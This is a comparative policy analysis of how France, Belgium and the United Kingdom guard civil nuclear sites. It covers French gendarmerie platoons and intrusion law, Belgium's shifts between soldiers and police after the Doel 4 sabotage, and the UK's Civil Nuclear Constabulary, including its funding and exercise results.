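The intrusions also showed that gendarmes may have to decide in the dark whether 55 people coming over a fence are protesters or attackers. The interior ministry told the inquiry that repeated protests could slow the gendarmes' reaction to real terrorists who approached in the same way. Boisserie worried that armed attackers might infiltrate a protest, because activist groups don't vet their members and often include foreigners unknown to the French police. Treating every intrusion as an attack until the vital points are safe is a sensible response, even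 if it gives the protesters more time on camera.

It is less clear what the gendarmes should carry when they meet people who are only trespassing. An agreement signed in January 2012 in the presence of EDF's chief executive provided stun guns for the platoons. Yet in 2018 Landais said nobody wanted the platoons to add less-lethal weapons such as rubber-ball guns. She pointed out that they had trained to fight terrorists, not to handle people who saw themselves as whistleblowers. This is a reason to have other units remove protesters, if those units can arrive without getting in the platoon's way.

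### The law of June 2, 2015

Until 2015 French courts usually treated an intrusion at a nuclear plant as trespass in someone's home. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros, but the sentences were much lighter. The paraglider pilot at Bugey got six months suspended. The Tricastin activists got three months suspended and had to pay 3,000 euros towards EDF's legal costs, and those at Fessenheim got two months suspended and a 1,000-euro fine. Boisserie complained that a court had recently given a 19-year-old the same sentence as the Bugey pilot for dressing up as a clown and frightening passers-by.

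The law of June 2, 2015 made intrusion at civil sites that hold nuclear material a specific offence. The maximum penalty now ranges from one year in prison and a 15,000 euro fine to seven years and 100,000 euros, depending on whether the intruders acted as a group, caused damage or carried weapons. A decree that October created a legally protected zone around each power plant. The operators have marked these zones with fences and warning signs.

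The maximum penalty is unchanged for someone who enters alone, unarmed and without breaking anything. The law is tougher on groups, and most of the Greenpeace actions involved groups. It did not end the intrusions, which happened again in 2017.

In May 2016 the interior ministry gave another reason for the law, in its reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 91228*. It hoped a specific offence would help separate protest from terrorism, so that the authorities could respond differently to each. The signs and new penalties may keep some protesters outside the fence, which would let the gendarmes be more suspicious of anyone who crosses it, but the gendarmes still wouldn't know what an intruder was carrying.

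The government has not tried to stop intruders by loosening the rules on shooting them. Landais noted that French rules on opening fire differ greatly from American ones. Boisserie, who wanted heavier sentences, wrote that American penalties for trespass were fairly mild and that the guards' readiness to use their weapons protected the sites better. He considered it unthinkable for France to do the same.

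### Enough gendarmes at three in the morning?

The 2018 parliamentary inquiry covered both safety and security. Over five months it heard 83 people under oath, visited several sites and made 33 recommendations. Pompili found that, despite the size of the platoons, very few gendarmes were sometimes present at certain hours. In one of the recommendations, she proposed a minimum of four per reactor at all times, which would mean 8 at a plant with two reactors, 16 at one with four, and 24 at Gravelines, which has six.

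By a rough estimate, keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts, leave, illness and training. An average platoon of 51 could then keep about ten gendarmes on duty, enough for two reactors but not for four. Gravelines would need around 120 gendarmes. Off-duty gendarmes living in nearby barracks could return in an emergency, but they would lose the advantage of already being at the plant.

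Yannick Rousselet of Greenpeace told the inquiry that the platoons were too small to deal with every possible attack. Dominique Minière, an EDF executive, replied that the right number depends on how many targets the gendarmes have to cover, since their job is not to chase intruders. His method is reasonable, but it leaves out the number of attackers, who can all go to one target while the gendarmes are spread across several. If forty people attacked one target, the number in the largest foreign attack the gendarmerie had studied, three or four gendarmes there would have to rely on very strong doors to keep them out.

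The members of the inquiry could not settle this because the government would not show them the classified directive that describes the threat. EDF, citing military secrecy, refused to give them drawings of the pools where spent fuel cools, although the fuel company Orano had shown them the plans of its pools at La Hague. When Pompili asked whether Greenpeace's criticisms were correct, Landais declined to answer.

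The pools matter because an attacker might fire a rocket at them from outside the fence, where the platoon could do little to stop it. Bolot said that in 2015 officials fired rockets from RPG-7s, an old and common launcher, at copies of the plants' walls, and that the walls held. Pompili pointed out that the most modern portable weapons can pierce 1.5 metres of concrete. She also found it hard to identify anyone with clear authority to order a thicker wall, and wanted the nuclear safety regulator to have that power. Giving the regulator that power seems more useful against rockets than adding gendarmes.

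### The guards of Orano and the CEA

The PSPGs began as a force for EDF's sites. The CEA and Areva, whose fuel business is now Orano, kept their own armed guards, the *formations locales de sécurité* (local security teams), with the police unit RAID as backup.

France's ordinary reactors have resident gendarmes, but Orano's plant at La Hague does not, even though it separates plutonium from spent fuel and so presents a greater risk of theft. History and money explain this better than risk does, since the platoons exist under a contract between the gendarmerie and EDF.

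Guards who work for the operator have the advantage of a single employer, and they may stay at one site for many years and come to know it better than gendarmes who move between postings. But they do not have the status of gendarmes. In a serious attack they would have to hand over to a police unit from a different organization, whereas a PSPG would hand over to the unit that trained it.

The two systems have begun to overlap. According to Pompili, by 2018 the gendarmerie was also deploying PSPGs at some CEA sites. This suggests that the authorities saw a limit to what the CEA's own guards could do, although her report does not give their reasons.

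### CoSSeN, a command that mostly coordinates

France had several sets of plans for the same kind of emergency because gendarmes guarded some sites, company guards protected others, and two elite units were in reserve. After a series of intrusions, three ministries asked a gendarmerie general, Pierre-Yves Cormier, in May 2015 to design a single body for nuclear security. The government created the resulting body, the Specialized Command for Nuclear Security (CoSSeN), on July 20, 2016. It belongs to the gendarmerie but answers to the interior ministry and the ministry responsible for nuclear security.

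CoSSeN aligns the different operational plans, circulates intelligence about nuclear sites, checks the people who enter them, and works out what training and equipment the police and gendarmes need, according to *Le Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire (CoSSeN) fête ses 5 ans*, an article on the French defence website Theatrum Belli. About 30 gendarmes, 15 police officers and 20 civilians do this work. Despite its name, CoSSeN is not part of the chain that would command the gendarmes during an attack.

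The last task deals with a gap in the chain of command described earlier. The platoons know their plants, but the ordinary police and gendarmes nearby, who would probably arrive before the GIGN, may lack both the training and the equipment to help them. Cormier wanted to identify these shortcomings before those units had to fight inside a reactor building.

Most of what the inquiry learned about CoSSeN concerned insiders. When someone applies to work at a nuclear site, CoSSeN searches for them in nine government databases, including files on criminal records and radicalization. The operator then decides whether to let the person in. In March 2018, the interior minister told the inquiry that CoSSeN had completed 125,000 checks and given 753 negative opinions in the first eight months of the new system. Fifteen of these opinions involved radicalization, and drug use was the most common reason.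 Two weeks later, Bolot gave totals of 150,000 checks and 500 negative opinions, so these numbers are best read as approximate.

The checks now take place every year instead of every three years. They work less well for foreign workers, because French files may hold little information about them. They also can't identify someone with a clean record who becomes dangerous later. In May 2018 somebody stole 150 padlocks from cabinets containing control-system computers at Flamanville. The equipment was intact, but Pompili took the theft as a sign that people working for the company or its contractors might be willing and able to do harm.

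She also wanted the operators to pay for CoSSeN, as EDF pays for the platoons. CoSSeN's budget was about 4.5 million euros a year, roughly a twentieth of what the platoons cost, and 13 of its 77 planned posts were empty. Filling them would have cost about 600,000 euros a year. That looks cheap compared with even one platoon, especially since the platoons can do little about an unsuspected insider.

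### Drones

In 2014 unidentified drones flew over several French nuclear plants, and four years later the authorities had no clear idea who was responsible. Boisserie warned that drones could gather sensitive information or drop explosives, and proposed a permanent ban on drone flights over civil nuclear sites. A law of October 2016 required owners to register drones heavier than 800 grams. Registration makes it easier to trace careless hobbyists, but an attacker would not register their drone.

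By April 2018 the state had a working system for detecting drones, but the ministries still had to install it at the sites they wanted to protect. Equipment to stop a hostile drone was not yet ready. The air force is responsible for policing the sky over the plants, but it designed its system around aircraft, which are much larger than drones and easier to see on radar.

Drones have since become a more urgent concern. In 2025 the Gendarmerie nationale listed counter-drone work among its responses to emerging threats. That November the commander of French air defence discussed the subject with the Assemblée nationale's *Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025), after unidentified drones had disrupted airports in several European countries.

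Two incidents at naval bases suggest how hard it is to stop drones. In December 2025 drones flew over the base of France's nuclear-armed submarines. The newspaper *Libération* reported that the defenders had "neutralized" them and that jamming was the usual method, according to *Drones fly over French strategic nuclear submarine base, media report* (Ruitenberg, 2025). In October 2026 large drones flew over the Toulon naval base at night during a military exercise to protect the harbour. The defenders tried jamming them but recovered none, and investigators were still looking for the pilots when *Brouillés en vain, des drones ont survolé de nuit la base navale* (Loupia, 2026) was published.

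The defence at Toulon may have had some effect even though no drone was recovered, because jamming can drive a drone away without bringing it down. But naval bases have military defenders on site, while a power plant has a platoon trained mainly to confront people on foot. Gendarmes who can block the corridor to a pump room can't stop a drone from flying over the building, and its pilot may be several kilometres away. Power plants therefore still depend on thick concrete and backup cooling systems for much of their protection against drones.

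## Belgium: from unarmed guards to soldiers, police and soldiers again

Belgium had no permanent armed force at its nuclear sites until March 2016. Soldiers and police have since taken turns guarding them, and the later changes resulted more from a shortage of police officers than from any new threat to the plants.

Belgium has two nuclear power stations: Doel, across the river Scheldt from Antwerp, and Tihange, in the province of Liège. In 2016 they had seven reactors in total, all run by the utility Electrabel. Belgium also has a research centre, SCK-CEN, at Mol, other nuclear sites nearby at Dessel and Geel, and a radioisotope plant at Fleurus. Theft is a bigger worry at the research sites than at the power stations. Matthew Bunn wrote in *Belgium Highlights the Nuclear Terrorism Threat and Security Measures to Stop It* (Belfer Center, Harvard, March 2016) that the research sites held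 enough highly enriched uranium for several nuclear bombs.

### Unarmed guards inside, police outside

For decades, unarmed private guards protected Belgium's reactors, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Belgium orders immediate security upgrade at its nuclear sites* (2016). A 2016 news article archived by News Sniffer reported that Belgian law did not allow Electrabel's guards to carry weapons. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote that the sites relied on local police and defence forces for an armed response.

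American officials complained vigorously about this in private. Security drills had shown that intruders can get into many nuclear sites very quickly, so police coming from off site might arrive after the thieves had left with the material. The Conversation's *Is Belgium's nuclear security up to scratch* traces the American concern to 2003 and the case of Nizar Trabelsi, a former professional footballer who had planned to bomb the Kleine-Brogel air base for al-Qaeda. The base holds American nuclear weapons, and anti-nuclear activists had repeatedly got into the protected area around its bunkers.

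### The turbine at Doel

On August 5, 2014, the Doel 4 reactor shut down automatically after its steam turbine seized. The turbine had lost its lubricating oil because someone had opened a valve by hand. The valve is for draining the oil into an emergency reservoir during a fire, but there was no fire and nobody had given an order. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*.

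According to *Doel 4*, Electrabel's own account, 600 people worked on dismantling and repairing the turbine before the reactor restarted on December 19. VRT NWS gave an early repair estimate of 30 million euros. Bunn later put the damage at 100 to 200 million dollars.

Belgian officials and the press called this sabotage, but it fits the IAEA's definition poorly. The turbine stood in the non-nuclear part of the plant, the reactor shut down as designed, and the damage mainly deprived Belgium of electricity. The case was alarming because investigators concluded that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. Someone who could reach that valve unnoticed might also have had access to more important equipment.

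Investigators had little evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. No camera covered the valve. One witness described an unknown man wearing dark clothing and glasses or safety goggles. Other suspicious signs included locks filled with glue and pumps that somebody had shut down. Federal prosecutors took over the case because of a possible terrorist motive, but after seven years the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry without charging anyone.

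In 2014, without waiting for a culprit to be identified, the nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control, ordered both power stations to add cameras, adopt a different badge system and follow a "four eyes" rule, under which staff may enter certain areas only in pairs (The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*). Electrabel also put additional locks on major installations and closed some areas to staff altogether, but the plants still had no armed responders.

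### Ten hours of video

In late November 2015, after the attacks in Paris that month, Belgian police raided a suspect's house and found a video of the comings and goings of a nuclear official who worked at SCK-CEN. Bunn wrote that the video was about ten hours long and that the cell behind the Paris attacks had recorded it with a hidden camera. The Belgian authorities believed that two brothers, Ibrahim and Khalid el-Bakraoui, had collected the camera. Both were later suspected of being suicide bombers in Brussels.

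Nobody has established what the video was for. Belgian regulators speculated that the cell might have planned to kidnap the official or a relative to get radioisotopes for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Bunn doubted this, since hospitals and industrial sites hold such material with much less protection. He thought the highly enriched uranium could have been the target, but stressed that finding an official's home falls far short of breaking into a research centre.

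The government first responded by planning a Federal Police quick response team for nuclear sites. The team would have given Belgium specialized armed police at its plants, somewhat like the French platoons, but recruiting and training them would take time.

### Soldiers before the bombings

The Council of Ministers decided on March 4, 2016 to send soldiers in the meantime. The bombings at Brussels airport and in the metro came 18 days later, on March 22. Some later accounts, including the Brussels Times' *Army called in to protect Belgian nuclear plant*, place the deployment after the attacks. But the Center for Public Integrity had already reported it on March 11, so the bombings cannot have caused it.

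The Center for Public Integrity thought publicity, including its own article about the American complaints, had contributed to the deployment. Jose de Pierpont, the foreign minister's spokesman, gave three other reasons: the IAEA had suggested the deployment, Electrabel had asked for it, and several other countries had similar protection. The IAEA's written recommendations leave the choice of responders to each state, so its suggestion may have been more about having an armed force on site than about using soldiers.

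Electrabel would have to pay for what it requested. Under an agreement that took effect on March 19, the Federal Police billed the company for the force at Doel and Tihange, according to the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Verlenging van de overeenkomst voor de beveiliging van de nucleaire sites* (2016). The operator paid, as in France, but the Belgian arrangement was temporary. The ministers renewed the agreement three months at a time until they approved a new protocol in December 2017.

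The military mission, called Operation Spring Guardian, started with 140 soldiers. A protocol between the army and the Federal Police placed them under police responsibility and management. Bunn reported that the authorities responded to the bombings by removing all non-essential staff from nuclear sites, to reduce the number of potential insiders. A review of personnel records also found about a dozen workers who should have lost their clearance, according to an opinion article in The New York Times.

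### What the soldiers were allowed to do

The ministers wrote that the police had to be in charge because only the police services could provide a rapid armed capability of this kind. They gave this reason when they renewed the agreement in 2016, and again in the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Verlenging van de overeenkomst voor de beveiliging van de nucleaire sites* (2017). The soldiers were a substitute until a new police directorate was ready.

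Nine months later, the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Nieuw protocol voor de beveiliging van nucleaire sites* (2017) stated that such a capability may not be entrusted to the police alone, which is nearly the opposite of the Council's earlier wording. This may be a drafting error, since the same text still included a plan for the police to take over from the soldiers.

Being under police management did not give the soldiers police powers. Michaël Freilich (2024), in *Wetsvoorstel betreffende de inzet van Defensie voor taken van openbare ordehandhaving*, a bill he put to the Chamber of Representatives with several colleagues, set out the position:

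| Action | Soldiers' position under the law as Freilich described it | What his bill would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity | No power | Yes, for a legitimate reason, but only police could consult databases |
| Search people | No power | Yes |
| Arrest or detain | No power to arrest | Detention for a limited time, followed by handover to the police |
| Use force or shoot | No specific power, so soldiers depended on general rules such as self-defence | Yes, including firearms |

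Freilich wrote mainly about Operation Vigilant Guardian, in which soldiers patrolled streets, stations and airports from 2015 to 2021. But the gap he described was in the general law, so soldiers at Doel would have faced it too unless a special rule covered them. He wrote that soldiers on the streets could often only watch and alert the police. They used force in three confrontations in Brussels, one in January 2016 and two in the summer of 2017, and he thought they could have been prosecuted for any of these.

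The rules on self-defence are the most serious difficulty at a nuclear plant. According to Freilich, self-defence requires an attack that is under way or imminent, unlawful, sufficiently serious and directed against a person. A soldier could therefore fire at someone shooting at a guard, but perhaps not at a saboteur threatening only a cooling pump.

Freilich wanted soldiers to be able to stop a threat before the conditions for self-defence were met, but he intended these powers to be temporary and local. The government was to use them only when the official threat level justified it and the police did not have enough staff.

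### The police take over, slowly

The new police unit was the Directorate of Security (DAB). In 2016 the press expected an armed team for the power stations to be ready the following year, with semi-automatic weapons and special training in responding to attacks (The Brussels Times' *Belgium's nuclear power stations soon to have anti-terrorist units*). The takeover took much longer because the DAB repeatedly struggled to recruit enough staff. The police completed it at Tihange in 2019 and at Doel only in 2022.

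By the end of 2022, no more than thirty soldiers were left, at Doel, Mol and Geel. The defence ministry ended the mission on December 31 "with the greatest discretion", in the words of The Brussels Times' *Police take over the task of securing nuclear sites from the military*. The mission had begun as a stopgap under a three-month agreement and lasted almost seven years.

The police guarded Doel alone for four months. In spring 2023 the Federal Police asked for soldiers there so that it could search more containers at the port of Antwerp, a major entry point for cocaine. The government agreed, which freed another 50 officers for the port. The threat to the plants had not grown, and a Belgian nuclear watchdog told the newspaper *L'Écho* that it had subsided. The soldiers stayed for a year.

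### Operation Vigilant Protector

On April 11, 2025 the government decided to send soldiers back to the nuclear sites on a larger scale. Interior minister Bernard Quintin and defence minister Theo Francken signed an agreement on June 10. The Council of Ministers approved the protocol on June 27, four days before the soldiers were due to start. The Council's announcement, *Accord de protocole relatif à la sécurisation de sites nucléaires* (2025), describes their task as helping the Federal Police provide an armed response at installations that use, produce or store nuclear material. The ministers did not say in the announcement who would pay.

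The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Operatieplan 2026 Defensie* (2025), a record of a committee briefing, gives the official timetable. The table lists it alongside the earlier missions.

| Site | Spring Guardian ended | Soldiers returned | Vigilant Protector start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doel | December 31, 2022 | May 2023 to May 2024 | July 1, 2025 |
| Tihange | 2019 | No | July 1, 2025 |
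| Mol, Dessel and Geel | December 31, 2022 at Mol and Geel | No | December 1, 2025 |
| Fleurus | Unclear | No | April 1, 2026 |

Sources disagree about several of these dates, mostly because they refer to different events. Spring Guardian's reported start ranges from March 4 to March 19, 2016, depending on whether the writer means the ministers' decision, the launch of the mission or the agreement with Electrabel. Belgian Defence gives May 1, 2023 for the return to Doel, while The Brussels Times gave May 2. One 2023 article also reported that the army reinforced the plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. If so, the reinforcement was temporary, because the guards were on their own again before 2016.

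The last two start dates in the table are less certain than the first two, because Belgian Defence's web page still describes Mol, Dessel, Geel and Fleurus as a later expansion. The page may be out of date, since the December 2025 briefing listed the Mol area with a start date that had already passed.

Figures for the number of soldiers differ. The Brussels Times' *Military personnel to secure nuclear sites from 1 July* (2025) gave 200 to 300 for the mission. In March 2026, before the planned start at Fleurus, Francken told parliament that 50 soldiers were guarding nuclear sites. The larger figure probably includes soldiers who are resting, training or waiting for their turn. For another guard mission that spring, Francken needed 600 people to keep 200 on duty. At that ratio, keeping 50 soldiers on duty would take 150, which explains only part of the difference.

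### The unions' case and the government's

Two police unions, SLFP Police and SNPS, activated a strike notice over the plan. They objected that Quintin had not consulted them and warned that the police would lose years of expertise. DAB officers who had chosen to protect nuclear plants now faced transporting prisoners or patrolling ports. According to The Brussels Times' *Federal police up in arms over the transfer of nuclear safety*, some had left the army to take the job, and soldiers would now replace them.

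The ministries replied that the DAB was short of staff and also had to take detainees to court, so inspectors were doing work meant for others. They said moving soldiers in would free about 200 police officers for Brussels and other parts of the country, The Brussels Times reported in *Military personnel to secure Belgium's nuclear sites*. Belgian Defence adds that the mission strengthens national preparedness and helps deter attacks.

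The government's case is strong if the only question is where 200 officers would be most useful. An officer who can search, question and arrest people has more use for those powers in a city with frequent shootings than at a plant where nothing happens for years. But the unions had identified a real drawback, which is that police who have spent several years learning a plant's buildings, staff and false alarms are hard to replace with soldiers on rotation. Belgian Defence says its teams come from all branches of the forces, so some of the soldiers may arrive with little experience of guarding a building of any kind.

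In June 2025 Francken planned to set up a territorial reserve within two years that would take over guarding the nuclear sites and perhaps embassies. A permanent reserve could give the sites more experienced guards than short rotations do, but it would still need powers that the law did not then give to soldiers.

### Competing demands in 2026

Belgium began 2026 with soldiers at its nuclear sites and soon gave soldiers other domestic tasks. After an explosion outside a synagogue in Liège on March 9, the government sent up to 200 soldiers to guard Jewish sites for three months, a number due to fall to 90 afterwards. On March 20 it approved another mission, in Brussels, for soldiers to patrol the railways with police and secure operations against drug gangs. The Belgian Council of Ministers' *Steun van Defensie aan bepaalde federale opdrachten van de Geïntegreerde Politie* (2026) capped the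 joint patrols at 45 soldiers at a time, for six months. In September the government extended the soldiers' presence in the stations by another six months, according to The Brussels Times' *Federal government extends the military's presence on the streets* (2026).

"With such a small army as ours, we cannot do everything," said Major General Jean-Pol Baugnée, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Military union to challenge military pension reform*. He complained that the army had become the easy way out. Francken himself told parliament in March that the forces were heavily burdened (The Brussels Times' *Soldiers to begin guard duty from Monday, starting with synagogues*).

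Fifty soldiers are few compared with these other missions, but the nuclear sites are vulnerable because they depend on the same pool of people. The police left Doel in 2023 because the port needed them more. If Belgium had to send troops abroad at short notice, ministers could have to decide whether to withdraw the soldiers too, and by then the police might have lost the officers who knew the plants.

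The government had promised a "Defence codex" by the end of 2025 that would set out when soldiers may act on their own authority. In March 2026 Francken admitted that it was unfinished. The draft still needed talks with the unions, an advisory review by the Council of State and a vote in parliament.

Drones make the gap a bigger problem. Energy Daily reported that one flew over Doel in December 2014, the day after the damaged reactor restarted. In early November 2025 Francken confirmed a series of drone flights near Kleine-Brogel, which he said were coordinated and resembled a spying operation (Arms Control Association's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response*). A month earlier he had told parliament that soldiers could detect drones and jam them to protect military property, but that their right to shoot them down was unclear. The Brussels Times' *Belgian military to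 get clear legal right to shoot down drones* reported that the codex would settle this. The existing powers were poorly suited to protecting a civil power station, which is not military property.

In November 2026 Quintin announced another force, a federal intervention reserve of 1,200 officers. It would include a unit of 400 people with both police and military training, according to BRF's *Gendarmerie 2.0*. They would suit a nuclear plant well, since they could fight an armed group and arrest a trespasser. But Quintin said the reserve's main task would be public order (The Brussels Times' *Minister shares vision for Belgian gendarmerie 2.0* (2026)), and riots in Brussels and Liège had prompted the idea.

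### What soldiers add at a nuclear plant

Soldiers make the biggest difference against an armed group that attacks from outside. Before 2016, such a group would have met unarmed guards, and the outcome would have depended on how soon the police arrived. Now armed soldiers are nearby day and night. Belgian Defence says their role in an incident is to intervene immediately "while waiting for the police".

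Holding attackers until then may prevent a theft, but it prevents sabotage only if the soldiers stop them before they reach the vital area. Belgian Defence says its people guard the "surroundings" of the facilities. They are well placed there to meet attackers at the fence, but if any got past, the soldiers would have to follow them into buildings the soldiers might hardly know.

Soldiers would not have stopped the sabotage at Doel 4, because whoever opened the valve was allowed to be there and needed no weapon. Cameras, a locked valve or the rule about working in pairs could have prevented it, and these measures cost far less than a garrison. They have limits too, since two colleagues can conspire or one can distract the other.

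The surveillance of the SCK-CEN official is a harder case, because soldiers at the gate cannot protect a family at home, and an official acting under threat would arrive with a valid badge and a familiar face. At that stage, the pairs rule and a discreet way for staff to report threats would help more than soldiers. Soldiers could help later if the kidnappers used the official to bring armed people in or tried to drive away with uranium.

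The two events that did most to change Belgian policy were therefore weak reasons to use soldiers in particular. A better reason was that the Paris attackers' network was willing to kill large numbers of people and had taken an interest in a nuclear site with no armed defenders. That threat justified an armed force, and in March 2016 the army could supply one within days.

Relying on soldiers is harder to justify ten years later. A fully staffed police unit would have clearer powers and know the sites better, but the DAB has struggled to provide one, and soldiers are safer than unfilled posts. Keeping a few DAB officers on every shift alongside the soldiers would preserve some of that knowledge and ensure that someone at the plant could arrest an intruder without waiting for a patrol car. This would take some of the 200 officers the government wanted to free, though probably only a small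 share.

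## United Kingdom: an armed police force for nuclear sites

Britain relies on a specialist police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC), to fight off an attack on a civil nuclear site. Its officers carry firearms, are on site day and night, and have police powers, so they don't face the legal limits that constrained Belgian soldiers. The companies that run the sites pay most of the cost.

### From the Atomic Energy Authority's police to the CNC

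The Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) grew out of the constabulary of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran much of Britain's early nuclear programme. A 1976 Act allowed the constabulary's officers to carry firearms. They also travelled with dangerous cargo. In March 1999 an MP asked about military protection for plutonium fuel being shipped to Japan from Sellafield, the large nuclear site in Cumbria. The minister replied that specially trained officers from the constabulary would protect it aboard armed ships (Hansard, 1999).

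By then other companies ran many of the sites these officers guarded, so it was odd for one nuclear organization to employ them all. The Energy Act 2004 moved the officers into a new force, separate from the operators, which began work in April 2005.

The Act gives CNC officers the powers of a constable on civil nuclear sites and within five kilometres of them. They also have these powers wherever they escort nuclear material, and when they pursue someone they suspect of taking it, even beyond the five-kilometre limit.

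British law also gives a site's defenders more scope to use force than the Belgian rules on self-defence do. In England and Wales, the Criminal Law Act 1967 lets anyone use reasonable force to prevent a crime. An officer who shot a saboteur at a cooling pump could rely on this without showing that the saboteur was attacking a person, though a court would probably want evidence that lives were at risk. A private guard has the same right, but firearms law makes it almost impossible to arm private guards in Britain.

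### Who does what at a British site

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's *Annual Business Plan 2026/27* describes most of the division of work.

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| Operator | Writes the security plan, maintains fences and alarms, employs unarmed guards to control access |
| CNC | Provides the armed response and escorts nuclear material |
| Local police force | Polices the wider area and can send reinforcements |
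| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Approves the security plan and evaluates exercises |
| Civil Nuclear Police Authority | Sets the CNC's objectives, appoints its senior officers and answers for its performance |
| Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Holds the Authority to account and finances large purchases |

Regulations made in 2003 require each operator to have a security plan approved by the regulator, and companies that carry nuclear material need a similar approved statement. In its guidance, ONR treats policing and guarding as an important part of showing compliance. The plan also determines how many armed officers the site gets, and therefore how much the operator pays, so an operator that wants fewer officers has to persuade the regulator first.

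Local police forces, rather than the CNC, provide armed protection at some less sensitive nuclear sites, according to an October 2025 government written answer to Parliament reposted in Salisbury CND's *Armed Police* (2025). This is an example of the IAEA's graded approach. Protection also changes as a site ages. The CNC left the Hunterston power station in Scotland on August 1, 2025, after 20 years, according to the Civil Nuclear Constabulary's *CNC bids farewell to Hunterston after 20 years* (2025). The plant had stopped generating in 2022, and EDF had since removed its fuel.

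### Customers on the board

The force answers to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, a public body that had nine members at the end of March 2026. Five, including the chair, were independent. The other four held senior posts in the industry: two at Sellafield Ltd, one at Dounreay (a former research reactor site on Scotland's north coast) and one at EDF's nuclear business. The authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) states that no member had an interest that might conflict with the role.

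That is true only in a narrow sense, because these four members' employers pay for the force and would presumably like to pay less. The members can't vote for fewer officers, since the number depends on plans that the regulator approves. But the Authority also decides on training, equipment and offices, and a board that wanted to save money could spend less on these without changing any security plan. On the other hand, people who run nuclear sites know things about them that outsiders would have to learn.

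The written answer to Parliament broke down the charges for 2024/25:

| Who paid | Million pounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 57.9 | 40% |
| Waste and decommissioning | 80.4 | 56% |
| Other nuclear sites | 6.0 | 4% |

Operators pay, as in France, but the largest group of them is public. Sellafield and Dounreay belong to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), which gets most of its money from the government. Taxpayers therefore largely funded more than half of the charges, though an operator paid them. Pompili's argument that a competitive company should pay for its own protection applies to EDF's British power stations, but hardly to a site where the state is cleaning up its own waste.

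The Authority spent 178.7 million pounds in 2025/26, up 16 percent from 154.1 million the year before. Most of the increase went on pay, because of earlier pay awards, higher pension and national insurance contributions, and officers who joined from another force. Its budget for 2026/27 is 194.5 million pounds for running costs and 14.1 million for capital projects. The ministry lends it money for the larger projects and the operators repay the loans gradually, so each purchase of new equipment adds to their bills for years.

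### How many officers are ready

At the end of March 2026, the CNC employed over 1,800 people at 13 sites in England and Scotland, nine of them nuclear. Civilian staff numbered 382, according to UK Defence Journal's *Nuclear police costs rise as stress cases nearly double*, which leaves roughly 1,400 police officers. If it takes five people to keep one post filled around the clock, as in the estimate for France, the CNC could keep about 280 officers on duty at a time. The real number is lower because some officers are trainees, managers or instructors, and others travel with shipments.

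Recruits take the Initial Foundation Programme, which more than 80 percent passed in 2025/26. New officers then continue with a two-year apprenticeship. The CNC trains its firearms officers at centres in Surrey, Cumbria and Caithness, under the same national licensing system as other police forces. Having to meet this outside standard makes it easier for CNC officers to work beside those of a local force.

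The force's main measure of readiness is *deployability*, the share of officers available for operational duty. It stayed above 90 percent throughout 2025/26. The targets are 90 percent of strength, meaning the officers the force has, and 80 percent of establishment, meaning the posts it is supposed to fill.

The difference can be large. Consider a site with 100 posts (an invented number).

| | Few vacancies | Many vacancies |
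|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 100 |
| Officers employed | 90 | 80 |
| Officers available | 82 | 73 |
| Share of strength | 91% | 91% |
| Share of establishment | 82% | 73% |

Both versions of the site meet the first target, but the second version has nine fewer officers available for duty and misses the second target. Staff shortages also occur in practice. The Authority underspent on pay in 2025/26 partly because of vacancies and because fewer recruits than expected had started training.

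A third target for 2026/27 is to have fewer than 24 "core capability shortfalls". The plan does not define the term, but it probably refers to times when a site lacks some of the armed cover that its security plan requires. If so, the force would tolerate almost two a month across all its sites. Being one officer short for an hour might count the same as a whole night without a team leader, which could be much more serious.

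The Authority's risk register reveals more about the force's problems than its headline figures do. It scores each risk from 1 to 25, with extra weight for impact. "Unable to deliver the core mission" scores only 10, which on the Authority's grid means an impact of four out of five and the lowest possible likelihood. The highest-scoring risk, at 18, is that the force's command and communications centre is inadequate. A shortage of firearms training facilities in the south and the risk of overspending come next, both at 17.

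The Authority expected the communications score to fall after it moved its headquarters in September 2026 and installed a new incident management system. But such a move can create new problems if staff have to learn a new building and new software at the same time.

Reported stress cases among staff rose from 29 to 54 in a year. The Authority attributed part of the increase to better reporting and linked 12 cases directly to site closures or to moving a training department.

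The CNC's three-year plan, which ends in 2027, includes working out what the force needs to fly drones and to counter them. The force had not finished this work when it published its 2026/27 plan.

### A perfect record in exercises

Each year the regulator, ONR, evaluates demonstration exercises in which nuclear site operators must show that their security arrangements work. The CNC provides the armed defenders. The Authority reported 100 percent success for the CNC's part in 2025/26, and ONR graded every exercise "adequate".

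In Britain, an outside body grades the CNC's exercises and the force publishes the grades. Boisserie could not point to as much for France. The British grades are hard to interpret because they are published without the scenarios. "Success" might mean that the officers beat the attackers, or that they followed the plan competently but lost. The CNC's exercise team also helps design the exercises, so the force has some influence over how it is tested.

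For 2026/27 the CNC aims to get through the exercises without ONR recommending any improvement. Managers might understandably want this, but it is a poor target for a test because the most useful exercise is often one that goes wrong and reveals a weakness before a real attacker finds it. A team that will be marked down for recommendations also has a reason to choose scenarios it already knows how to handle.

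The force ran a harder exercise at Dounreay on September 23, 2026. In the scenario, a lorry was taking a flask of nuclear material to the railway station at Georgemas Junction when attackers crashed a car to stop it. Armed men then tried to steal the flask. The exercise closed the A9, the main road in the area, for several hours, according to a *John O'Groat Journal* article reposted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear material theft from Dounreay was scenario for emergency response exercise* (2026). According to a BBC report reposted in nuclear-news' *Armed police train for an attack on nuclear shipment from Dounreay* (2026), police also "arrested" a Dounreay employee as part of the exercise, which suggests that the scenario included an insider.

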